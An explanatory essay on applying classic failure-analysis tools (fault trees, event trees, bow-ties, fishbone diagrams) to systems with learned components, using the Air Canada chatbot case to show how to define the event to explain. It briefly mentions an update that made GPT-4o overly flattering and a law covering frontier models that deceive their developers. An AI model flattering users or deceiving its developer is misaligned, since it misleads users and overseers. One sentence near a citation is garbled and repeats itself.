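# Fault trees, five whys and barrier analysis for failures involving learned components

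## The tools and what they assume about the parts of a system

Failure analysis is the branch of engineering that studies why a system failed or how it could fail. Its main tools are the fishbone diagram, the five whys, the fault tree, the event tree, the causal-factor chart, barrier analysis and the bow-tie. Most of these date from the mid-twentieth century and come from factories, missile programmes, nuclear power stations and chemical plants. Investigators still use all of them.

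Many systems under investigation now contain a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules, together with the software that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. Examples include a neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image and the language model behind a chatbot. When such a system causes harm, investigators usually use the same diagrams as for older systems. How far anyone should trust the result depends on what those diagrams assume about the parts.

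### Seven tools

The fishbone diagram comes from Japanese quality control, where Kaoru Ishikawa popularised it in the 1960s. A team writes the problem at the head of the fish, say "the cooling water stopped", draws a bone for each family of causes, such as machines, methods, materials and people, and adds candidate causes to each bone. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes the method as reasoning backward from a risk to its sources by repeatedly asking "why?" or "how might that occur?". The result is a list of possible causes grouped by family, but the diagram does not show which of them caused the problem.

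Toyota's five whys is even simpler. Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind the company's production system, liked the example of a machine that stops because a fuse blew. The fuse blew because a bearing ran dry, the bearing ran dry because the oil pump was weak, the pump was weak because its shaft had worn, and the shaft had worn because the pump had no strainer to keep metal scrap out. Replacing the fuse would have kept the machine running for only a few weeks. The method produces a single chain of causes that ideally ends at something the factory can fix permanently.

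Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories with developing the fault tree for the US Air Force around 1961, to study the Minuteman missile's launch control system amid concern about an accidental launch. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, reprints Bell's explanation, which starts with a household hot-water tank. The tank bursts if the relief valve sticks and the heat stays on because the thermometer, the controller or the gas valve has failed. An analyst starts with one unwanted event, the top event, and works backwards through logical rules, called gates, to basic events that need no further breakdown. The output is a list of the combinations of basic events that can cause the top event and, where data exist, the top event's probability.

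An event tree runs in the opposite direction to a fault tree. It starts from one initiating event, such as the loss of cooling, and branches on whether each later step succeeds, such as the alarm sounding or the operator shutting the plant down. Each path ends in a different outcome. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 made the technique standard in nuclear power. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) explain in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that event trees work well alongside fault trees. The event tree lays out the sequence of events, and a fault tree gives the probability that a particular system fails at its point in the sequence, given everything that has happened before. A full analysis of the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of such sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

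Accident investigators in US transport and nuclear agencies developed the causal-factor chart in the 1970s. It is a timeline of the accident that also lists the conditions that made each event possible. For example, the event "operator restarts pump" might have the conditions "night shift short of one person" and "pressure gauge out of sight".

In the same period, the physician William Haddon promoted the idea that an injury is a harmful transfer of energy that something could have blocked. Barrier analysis grew out of this idea. A barrier is anything meant to prevent or reduce harm from a hazard, such as a guard rail, a relief valve or a second signature. The analyst lists the barriers that should have been in place and records whether each one worked, failed or was missing.

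A bow-tie combines several of these tools in one diagram. A fault tree on the left leads into a central event, an event tree leads out to the right, and barriers sit on the lines on both sides. TUHH's *Bow-tie analysis* (2019), a method sheet from the Hamburg University of Technology, traces the first diagrams to a course that the chemical company ICI gave in Australia in 1979, though the exact origin is unclear. Shell adopted the method in the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988. Practitioners have since standardised the vocabulary. CCPS / EI's *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a handbook from two industry bodies, sets criteria for barriers and for "degradation controls", the measures that keep those barriers working.

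### A small fault tree, worked through

Take a plant with a main pump, a backup pump and one power supply that feeds both. The top event is "no cooling water". There are three basic events:

- $A$: the main pump is broken.
- $B$: the backup pump is broken.
- $P$: the power supply is dead.

The output of an OR gate occurs when at least one of its inputs occurs. The output of an AND gate occurs only when all of them do. (A third common gate needs $k$ of its $n$ inputs, as when a plant with four pumps can spare one but not two.) The main pump delivers nothing if $A$ or $P$ occurs, the backup delivers nothing if $B$ or $P$ occurs, and the water stops only if both pumps deliver nothing. With a plus sign for OR and multiplication for AND, the tree reads

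$$T = (A + P)(B + P) = P + AB.$$

The simplification holds because both brackets are true if the power is dead, whatever the state of the pumps, and if the power is on, they are both true only when both pumps are broken. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any event were removed. This tree has two, $\{P\}$ and $\{A, B\}$. The set $\{A, P\}$ also stops the water, but it is not minimal because $P$ is enough by itself.

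Suppose that when the plant needs water, the main pump is broken with probability 0.01, the backup pump with probability 0.02, and the power supply with probability 0.001. For independent events, an AND gate multiplies the probabilities, so both pumps are broken with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. For rare events, an OR gate approximately adds them, so the top event has a probability of about 0.001 + 0.0002 = 0.0012. The exact figure is 0.0011998.

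A classic mistake is to skip the algebra and work up the original tree gate by gate. This gives about 0.011 for one pump line and 0.021 for the other, which multiply to 0.00023, a fifth of the true value. The multiplication treats the shared power supply as two separate supplies. Boeing warned that when branches with a common event meet at an AND gate, the uncorrected arithmetic always makes the system look safer than it is.

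The cut sets also show where to spend money on improvements. Making the backup pump ten times as reliable lowers the probability of the top event only from 0.0012 to 0.00102, while halving the failure probability of the power supply lowers it to 0.0007. The set $\{A, B\}$ is worth checking even though its calculated probability is small. If the two pumps are the same model, one manufacturing defect can stop both, and 0.01 × 0.02 then underestimates the probability that both fail. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to read any cut set of identical parts as a sign of possible common-cause failure, the failure of several supposedly separate components for one shared reason.

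### Before an accident and after it

Engineers use the same fault tree to predict an accident and to explain it afterwards. Before the accident, every minimal cut set is still possible, and the analyst wants to know which ones contribute most to the probability of the top event. Afterwards, the analyst wants to know which combination of basic events caused it. The probabilities still help the analyst decide what to check first. In the pump example, a dead power supply accounts for 0.001 of the 0.0012 probability that the water stops, so an investigator who knows only that the water stopped should put about 83% on the power supply and check the breaker first. Once the breaker turns out to be fine, the 83% no longer applies, and the pumps are the only possible cause left.

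Causal-factor charts and the five whys need an actual event to work on. Event trees and bow-ties are mostly used to analyze possible future accidents, though an investigator can also trace the path that a past accident took through them. Fishbone diagrams can be used for both past and possible future failures.

A fault tree drawn before the accident can also mislead an investigator. Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that a fault tree includes only the causes the analyst judged realistic, not all possible causes. If the true cause is missing, an investigator who eliminates branches one by one will confidently blame whichever branch is hardest to rule out.

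### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. Given an image as a list of numbers, it multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. It repeats this layer after layer to produce a few output numbers, such as a score for whether the image contains a pedestrian. Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. A training algorithm repeatedly runs examples through the formula, compares the outputs with the desired answers, and adjusts all the weights a little to shrink the difference. Developers then usually freeze the weights and put the network to use.

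With the weights frozen, the formula gives the same output for the same input. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies this to an aircraft system in which a network looks for "No Entry" signs in camera images and the system warns the crew. Let $f$ be the network and $g$ the true relation between images and signs, which nobody can write down in full. For any particular image $x$, either $f(x) = g(x)$ or it does not, and that doesn't change from one day to the next. Pai calls such a network deterministic, and its correct and incorrect responses systematic. Unlike a burst pipe, a missed sign comes from a fault that was there all along and has an effect only when the camera takes an image that the network gets wrong. The randomness lies in which images the camera happens to take.

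Not everyone describes networks this way. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) speaks of *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026)

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* calls the behaviour of machine-learning models non-deterministic and gives this as one reason why hardware techniques do not apply to them.

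The two descriptions fit different set-ups. A chatbot's network computes the same probabilities for the same text, but the program around it draws each word at random from those probabilities. Some graphics processors also add numbers in an order that varies with their workload, which changes the rounding. With a fixed random seed and a fixed order of operations, Pai's description holds. An investigator who has the exact input, weights and settings can then replay the failure as often as needed, which isn't possible with a physical failure such as a burst pipe.

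### Five assumptions

Fault trees and event trees treat each part as either working or failed. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this binary outcome intrinsic to the fault tree and acknowledge that even a half-open valve is hard to model. A network's errors, however, vary in degree. A detector may place a pedestrian half a metre too far left or detect her a second late, and the analyst has to choose how large an error counts as failure. Nothing in the network is broken, whether the error is above or below that threshold. Engineers call a limit in the network's ability a performance insufficiency, and a circumstance that makes it dangerous, such as glare, a triggering condition.

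The arithmetic also requires each part to have a stable failure rate, which is its expected number of failures per unit of time. Boeing's ground rules assumed that failures occur at random and that a three-year rate for electronic parts holds for ten years unless there is information to the contrary. This is a fair approximation for resistors and relays. A network has no such rate, because its weights do not wear out and how often it errs depends on its inputs. Moving it from a dry city to a snowy one can multiply its errors without changing any weight. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in use and those in training or testing. Conventional software raises a similar difficulty, and aviation dealt with it by not putting a number on software failure. Instead, as Pai explains, the guidelines demand a more rigorous development process for more critical software.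 Pai expects regulators to require numbers for learned components, and one can define a probability of failure from the frequency of the inputs that a network gets wrong.

A fault tree also assumes that analysts know the logic connecting the parts. Bell's analysts could follow a firing signal through the Minuteman circuit diagrams, module by module, and write a gate for each junction. Boeing told its contractors to continue the tree down to the level where they could readily substantiate a probability. A neural network has no such level. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that current models are not assemblies of parts that people designed and can interpret one by one. Researchers do recover some of the internal structure, but *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a paper on the road-vehicle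 safety standard, notes that retraining on slightly different data can change that structure arbitrarily.

A fault is a departure from what a part should do, so somebody must first specify what it should do. Boeing's baseline was the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated". For a learned component, examples largely replace the specification, and they are always incomplete. Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone could fully specify "pedestrian". Engineers can still write partial rules, such as a maximum height of nine feet, and a general requirement to identify pedestrians, which they can trace to a hazard. The best argument for keeping the old methods, from the same paper, is that a bad training set is a new type of fault but its effect is an incorrect output for some input, as with most software failures, so the analysis of failures needs no change. That seems right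 for analysis above the level of the component, where only the wrong output matters, but it is much less helpful to someone who has to explain why the component produced that output.

The last assumption is that failures are independent, which justified multiplying 0.01 by 0.02 in the pump example. Two networks trained on similar data may well misread the same image at the same time and for the same reason.

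| Tool | Main assumption | What a learned component does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fishbone diagram | The team knows the families of causes in advance | The usual bones have no place for training data or unfamiliar inputs |
| Five whys | Each answer has a cause that someone can find | The chain stalls at "the network computed that output" |
| Fault tree | Parts work or fail, at known rates, through known logic | The tree has no natural events below the network, and error frequency moves with the inputs |
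| Event tree | Each step succeeds or fails with a known probability, given the steps before | Outputs come in degrees, and an input that defeats one step may defeat the next |
| Causal-factor chart | Records and witnesses reveal the conditions behind each event | A decisive condition may lie in training, long before the timeline starts |
| Barrier analysis | Each barrier has a defined job | A learned filter has no complete definition of what it should stop |
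| Bow-tie | Barriers on a line fail separately | One unusual input can pass several barriers |

### Whether to replace the tools or adapt them

Some safety researchers, most prominently Nancy Leveson of MIT, think these tools had problems long before neural networks. In slides hosted by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, Leveson treats the bow-tie, domino and Swiss cheese models as versions of one model, in which an accident is a chain of events. Leveson argues that, by strict chain logic, smoking does not cause lung cancer, because some smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. Leveson judges the model by whether it gives the most useful explanation, and concludes that it does not for complex systems.

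Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, makes the case with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, where no protective device failed before the reactor burst. Operators were warming up the reactor after replacing the catalyst. Everyone believed that the catalyst could not react with the ethylbenzene they were using, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and gave off gas. An automatic system then closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, and trapped the gas. Leveson's alternative, a model called STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts map the human and automatic controllers, up to managers and regulators, and look for ways their actions, or their assumptions about the state of the plant, could let the system become dangerous.

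The case against fault trees that contain only broken parts is strong, but the case against fault trees in general is weaker, because the Minuteman notation already had a symbol for an event that analysts expect to occur normally. "Outlet closes on high liquid level" could sit under an AND gate next to "reaction produces gas". But analysts would first have had to realise that the reaction was possible, and no notation could supply that idea. Leveson would answer that a search through controllers and their beliefs makes analysts likelier to think of it, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. By Leveson's own account, very few scientific comparisons exist. The best of them, at a fertiliser plant, compared STAMP's hazard-analysis method, STPA, with HAZOP, a structured search for deviations from normal operation. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a valve problem that contributed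 to a hydrogen fire. This result counts against HAZOP, but the comparison did not test fault trees or bow-ties.

Others keep the diagrams and change what counts as an event. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe how the car industry, which used to ask only what happens when parts fail, now also asks whether a system is safe when it works as intended. The same causal modelling applies, but it covers limits of capability as well as faults. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) likewise proposes to build on the bow-tie. The camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Leveson presents STAMP as an extension of the older model. According to *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025), ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of intended functions in vehicles, recommends both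 STPA and an adapted fault tree.

STAMP also has difficulties with learned components. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists as an open question whether STAMP's techniques need changes for systems that developers specify through examples. The controller's representation of the process state is likely to be one source of trouble. An analyst can look for it in named variables in conventional software, but a neural network may not have one, and if it does, it is somewhere in the network's arithmetic.

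## Defining the event to be explained when a model's output causes harm

With any of these tools, investigators first have to write down what they want to explain. In a fault tree this is the top event, and its wording determines what the rest of the tree can contain. Stamatelatos and colleagues know of a surprising number of analyses that went wrong because the analyst felt sure of the top event and never checked it with the person who needed the answer. They advise analysts to define success first and count anything short of it as failure. For example, if a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to start and run for 12 hours, it fails if two of them don't start or don't run that long. With this definition, people can agree after 12 hours on whether the event happened.

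People can argue for a long time about whether a chatbot gave a bad answer.

### Why a bad answer is hard to pin down

For most requests to a generative model, meaning one that produces text, images or code, nobody has specified the correct output. A contract has thousands of acceptable summaries, and a summary can be slightly too long, slightly misleading or missing one clause. The original *Fault Tree Handbook* of 1981 notes that people agree on failure more easily than on success. They may dispute whether a new aircraft is good enough, but not whether one that crashed in flames has failed. An investigator can likewise look for one statement in the output that is plainly wrong when checked against a reference. If the summary gives a notice period of 30 days and the contract gives 90, the investigator can identify the error without a full definition of a good summary. Some outputs, such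 as advice to a grieving person, have no such reference, so the event has to be a recorded judgement, for example "all three clinical reviewers rated the reply unsafe".

The top event has to include the setting as well as the output, because the same text can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. A convincing fake email from a bank is useful in a staff training course but dangerous in a stranger's inbox. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that risk assessment of general-purpose systems has to go beyond narrowly defined accuracy and planned behaviour and cover what the systems do in their surroundings. The setting matters for mechanical parts too. In the 1981 handbook's example of a man driving to work, broken windscreen wipers are a small annoyance in clear weather, but in heavy rain they rank as worse than arriving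 half an hour late. The car industry similarly looks at hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle and not only at a network's output.

Random sampling also makes failures hard to reproduce, because a prompt may produce a bad answer only sometimes. If it does so 5% of the time, an investigator who reruns it 20 times still has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). If it does so once in a thousand tries, the investigator needs about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the bad answer. Failing to reproduce a bad answer is therefore weak evidence against a complaint. The event should be the specific reply the user received, as recorded in a log or screenshot, rather than the prompt's tendency to produce bad answers, which is a probability and not something that either happened or didn't.

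### Four candidate events in the Air Canada case

The top event can be placed at several points between the model's computation and somebody's loss. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, gives enough detail to compare them.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt booked a flight to Toronto the same day and a return flight on 16 November, both at full fare, then applied for the reduced rate but did not get it. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words".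 A tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

| Candidate top event | In this case | What it brings into view | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output generated | The chatbot composed a reply that contradicted the policy page | The chatbot's design, its source texts, the customer's question | Everything that could have caught the error afterwards |
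| Output delivered | The reply appeared on Moffatt's screen | Also any check between the chatbot and the screen | Why the customer believed it |
| Output relied on | Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets, expecting a refund | Also the link to the correct page, the site's layout, a phone call to the airline | How the airline handled the claim |
| Harm | Air Canada refused the refund and Moffatt lost the difference | Also the refund policy and the refusal | Identical replies that cost nobody anything |

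Each later event takes in more because a fault tree runs backwards from its top event and cannot contain anything that happened after it. The algebra makes this plain. Let $G$ be "the chatbot generates the wrong rule", $D$ "the reply reaches the customer uncorrected", $R$ "the customer buys a full-fare ticket because of that belief" and $N$ "the airline refuses the claim". Customers could also pick up the wrong rule elsewhere, perhaps from an old web page or a telephone agent. Call that $B$. The harm is then

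$$H = (GD + B)\,R\,N,$$

with two minimal cut sets, $\{G, D, R, N\}$ and $\{B, R, N\}$. An analyst who takes $G$ as the top event will never draw $B$, $R$ or $N$. The natural remedy will be to correct the chatbot, which is what Air Canada's representative had in mind in telling Moffatt that the company had noted the issue for an update. That is worth doing, but a customer who had read an old web page would still lose money in the same way.

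The employees who refused the claim were following the policy, so nothing had failed. $N$ still belongs in the tree, as does the outlet at Moerdijk that closed as designed.

Always choosing the harm as the top event has three drawbacks. First, it may be too broad. The 1981 handbook cautions that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, while one that is too specific gives too narrow a view of the system. Second, the harm also depends on matters that have little to do with the chatbot. If Air Canada had paid the claim, $H$ would not have occurred, and the chatbot could have gone on giving the same answer to everyone else. Third, a tree that ends in harm includes the injured person's own decision, $R$, which is then easy to blame. $R$ is in the cut set because the harm required it, but that does not make it a mistake. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the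 correct rule elsewhere on the site, and the tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

The choice of event should depend on who will act on the result. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate this with a doorbell. The doorbell's designer treats a switch that fails to make contact as one possible cause among several, while the switch's designer treats it as the failure to be explained. Similarly, a chatbot supplier will want to explain $G$, and an airline or a consumer regulator will want to explain $H$. A sensible default is to explain the latest event that whoever commissioned the analysis can influence, and to keep the earlier ones as intermediate events in the tree. For an agent that takes many steps, each action is also a candidate.

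### Incidents and hazards

Official definitions draw a line across the same chain. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out the wording of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An AI incident is any occurrence, single or drawn out, in which building an AI system, using it or a malfunction in it "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Four kinds of harm count:

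- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- damage to property, communities or the environment

A situation that has caused no harm but "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" is an AI hazard, and this includes near misses. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so the Air Canada case was a small incident. If Moffatt had read the same reply but never booked, it would have been a hazard. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions and adds 29 criteria for reports. Safety engineers use "hazard" more broadly, for a source of danger such as gas under pressure, so an investigator who writes for both audiences should state which meaning applies.

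Definitions of an incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts near harm as well as actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act with California's SB 53. The AI Act requires actual harm for a "serious incident", while SB 53 also covers some cases in which a frontier model deceives its developer and materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

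These definitions help a company decide whether to file a report. They make poor top events because calling something an AI incident in the OECD's sense assumes that an AI system led to the harm, which is usually what the investigation is supposed to find out.

### One bad answer or too many

Suppose each reply from a service has a one in a thousand chance of being harmful, and the service sends a million replies a month. About 1,000 of them will be harmful. If the replies are independent, the count will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100. Some customers are bound to receive a harmful reply, and which ones do is a matter of chance. It is therefore more useful to ask why the rate is 1,000 per million instead of 10, and why nothing caught the harmful replies before they were sent, than to ask why a particular customer received one.

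The top event of a fault tree must be something that either happened or did not. When the question is why a model tends to produce harmful replies, the top event is therefore that their rate passed a stated limit in a given period, such as "harmful replies exceeded 100 per million in March".

An average can conceal a very specific fault, though. Let $f(q)$ be the share of traffic that consists of question $q$, and $p(q)$ the chance that the reply to it is harmful. The overall rate is

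$$r = \sum_q f(q)\,p(q).$$

A service can have an error rate of one in a thousand because every question carries that risk, or because it always answers one question wrongly, that question makes up a thousandth of the traffic, and every other reply is fine. In the second case, it makes sense to ask why this particular reply was wrong, since the cause is specific to that question and may be as simple as an outdated source page. Rerunning the prompt a hundred times with fresh random sampling will usually distinguish the two cases. If nearly every reply is wrong, the investigator should treat the complaint as a single event and look for its particular cause. If none is wrong, the chance of a bad reply to that prompt is probably below 3%, and the service's error rate is the better thing to explain. The Air Canada decision does not mention any such test.

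Some failures are visible only as a change in how often a behavior occurs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses the update of 25 April 2025 that made OpenAI's GPT-4o "overly flattering or agreeable". An investigator might learn little from a single flattering reply, because earlier versions presumably flattered people occasionally too. The event to explain is the increase in flattery after the update. OpenAI hypothesized that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause it.

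Reviewers usually measure the rate of harmful replies by reading a sample. If they find 10 among 10,000 replies, the best estimate is 1,000 per million, with a 95% confidence interval from about 480 to 1,840. An investigator could conclude from this that the service exceeded a limit of 100 per million, but not that it exceeded a limit of 900. The investigator should set the limit before seeing the count, because a limit chosen afterwards can be made low enough for almost any count to exceed it.

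The denominator matters just as much. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk about the OECD's incident monitor, reported that the number of incidents is rising while their share of all detected AI-related events stays stable. "Incidents increased" and "the incident rate increased" are different top events, and only the first occurred in these data. Because the monitor draws on news media, its rate measures the share of AI events in the news that are incidents, not how often AI systems fail per use.

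A single event still needs explaining when the harm is so severe that even one case is unacceptable, or when an injured person wants an answer. The tribunal did not need to know how many other customers had received the same reply. There is no settled practice for failures that recur only a handful of times. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of one failure count as one incident or many. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a category of "variants", which share their causes and the AI system with a known incident and produce similar harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident. In doubtful cases it keeps records separate, because merging them wrongly erases an incident, while failing to merge them only leaves a duplicate. An investigator can start with the same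 rule and combine the cases into a rate event once the evidence points to a shared cause.

### Four tests for the wording

A usable top event is observable, dated, bounded and neutral about the cause.

An event is observable if two people with the same records would agree on whether it happened. For example, "The reply offered a refund after travel" is observable because Moffatt kept a screenshot, whereas no record could establish whether "the chatbot misunderstood the question".

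The date of an output may be the only way to find out which version of a model was running, because operators can change the model or its instructions without telling users. The harm is often harder to date than the output. Moffatt's loss could date from the first purchase on 11 November or from the refusal months later, and the tribunal calculated interest from 17 November, the day of the first refund request. Sidhu and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in the European Commission's reporting template, where the "end date" could be the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. An investigator can avoid this confusion by stating which event each date refers to and which dates are estimates.

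An event is bounded when its description specifies the system, the people affected and the period. "Air Canada's chatbot gives bad advice" is unbounded, so an investigation of it could never finish. The analysis of a tightly bounded event can still be thorough. According to the 1981 handbook, the Minuteman analysts drew only three fault trees, one of them for an inadvertent programmed launch, and worked through the whole missile system in doing so.

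"The model hallucinated" fails the test of neutrality because it explains the event, by saying that a language model made something up, instead of describing it. Anyone who starts from that explanation will not look for an outdated policy document, a scripted answer that an employee wrote, or a rule copied from a different fare. The explanation is also unsupported in the Air Canada case. The tribunal noted that the airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not establish that a language model was involved. This wording passes all four tests: "On 11 November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website showed one customer a reply offering bereavement refunds after travel, contrary to the airline's policy page."

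## Listing candidate causes with a fishbone diagram

After agreeing on the event, investigators need a list of possible causes. A fishbone session produces one quickly, but the categories a team starts with largely determine which causes it finds.

The team works through the bones, asking "why?" until the answers stop being useful. In an aviation example from Koessler and Schuett, the event is a failed tyre. The team writes "mismatched tyres" on the machinery bone and adds the cause of the mismatch, which is that an old tyre was replaced with a newer version. Finally, everyone checks the diagram for gaps and discusses which causes matter most.

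### Why the factory categories fit badly

Factories often use six categories: machine, method, material, manpower, measurement and environment. (Other sets exist, and the one Koessler and Schuett describe includes management and money.) These categories suit a single process, making a product. A learned component involves two processes, which may be a year apart. Training produces the model, and serving runs it for users. Most of the labels are therefore ambiguous. "Material" could mean the training data or the customer's question. "Machine" could mean the chips that trained the network, the chips that run it now, or the network itself. If a team writes "bad data" under "material", its members may have different causes in mind.

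"Environment" is ambiguous in another way, because it means weather and lighting to a safety engineer but the software libraries installed on a server to a programmer. "Measurement" applies best to learned components, because a model's tests serve much the same purpose as a factory's gauges.

### Nine categories for a learned component

| Category | What belongs there | Example of a candidate cause |
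|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | The examples the model learned from | Annotators labelled cyclists as pedestrians |
| Training objective | The quantity that training increased or reduced | Raters preferred confident answers to correct ones |
| Model and training run | Architecture, settings, the run itself | The learning rate was ten times too high |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release | The test set had no night images |
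| Prompts and context | Instructions, retrieved documents, earlier conversation | The chatbot's source texts included an old policy page |
| Serving software and hardware | Everything that runs the trained model | A library update changed how the system splits text |
| Conditions of use | Users and surroundings, including triggering conditions | Low sun shone into the camera |
| Human oversight | People who check or override outputs | Reviewers had ten seconds per case |
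| Organisation | Budgets, deadlines, incentives, responsibilities | The launch date left no time to repeat the tests |

Two categories are worth keeping separate if the team would look for evidence of each in a different place. Label errors show up in annotation files, a poor objective in the training code, and a serving fault in deployment logs.

The order of the categories roughly follows the life of a model. Ishikawa's original diagrams for product quality also followed the production steps from left to right, and Koessler and Schuett suggest sorting AI risks by stages such as data, pre-training, fine-tuning, testing and deployment. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, use similar headings for a long catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI. They intend it as a checklist, warn that it is not exhaustive, and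 treat their overlapping categories as a search aid. A fishbone team likewise need not worry much about which category a cause goes under, as long as somebody writes it down. The last two categories are included because technical taxonomies tend to omit people and institutions. For agents, Ezell and colleagues instead divide causes into system, contextual and cognitive factors.

### How researchers built the taxonomies

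In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum discussions and found 149 about faults specific to deep learning. They also interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. Their taxonomy has 92 types of fault under five headings: model; tensors (the arrays of numbers that networks work on) and inputs; training; use of graphics processors; and use of programming interfaces. In a survey of 21 other developers, 95% had encountered problems with training data, but only 24% had encountered a missing, redundant or wrong layer.

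The interviews contributed 27 types that the written material did not contain. "Not enough training data" came up 14 times in interviews and never in the online sources, where people mostly asked about code that crashed. A fishbone team of only the engineers who run a system is likely to miss the same causes, so it should include someone who trained the model and someone who prepared the data.

Humbatova and colleagues set aside library incompatibilities as ordinary programming problems. Those turn out to matter a great deal to people who run language models themselves. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, classified 705 failures that users of the open models DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen had reported. In 239 of them the model ran but its output was wrong, often garbled or repetitive. The researchers attributed 67 of the 239 to incompatible software or systems,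 63 to incorrect settings and 41 to faults in the tokenizer and related text processing. (A tokenizer splits text into the pieces, called tokens, that a model reads.)

This is a good reason to check the serving software early, but it does not show that learned behaviour rarely causes bad answers. Yu and colleagues excluded failures from pre-training, the stage in which a developer creates the model, and had no category for anything the model learned. They put all 239 cases under technical headings and none under "unknown".

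*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes a way to infer causes from public reports in the AI Incident Database, whose readers seldom know the exact causes. An annotator first records the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from the reports. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal to infer the likely method, such as a transformer network, and uses the goal and method to infer technical causes of failure, such as distributional bias. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential" and links it to the passage that supports it.

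In the first 41 incidents, annotators recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, and 51% of all labels, including those for goals and methods, were marked only as "potential". Even with these marks, earlier guesses guide later ones, so a cause can become common in the database partly because annotators have seen it there before.

Its order is still useful for a fishbone session, because many causes are possible only for certain kinds of system. In the Air Canada case, nobody established whether the chatbot used a language model. Until somebody does, the bones for data, objective and training run can list only causes that would apply if it did.

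### How far annotators agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

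Published values are often high. Yu and colleagues report more than 0.92, and *Why Attention Fails* (2025), a taxonomy of faults in attention-based networks, reports 0.928 for root causes. But annotators reach such values after a lot of training. For *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (2019), two raters started close to 0, reached 0.82 after a training session and later passed 0.9. The raters for *Towards Understanding the Faults of JavaScript-Based Deep Learning Systems* (2022) started at 0.39. Those for *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* (2023) reached 0.46 with their original scheme and 0.79 after modifying it.

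The early figures are a better guide to what happens when a new team meets for an afternoon. A written definition and a borderline example for each bone should help. Even a high kappa shows only that two people read the same report the same way, and both will repeat any errors in it.

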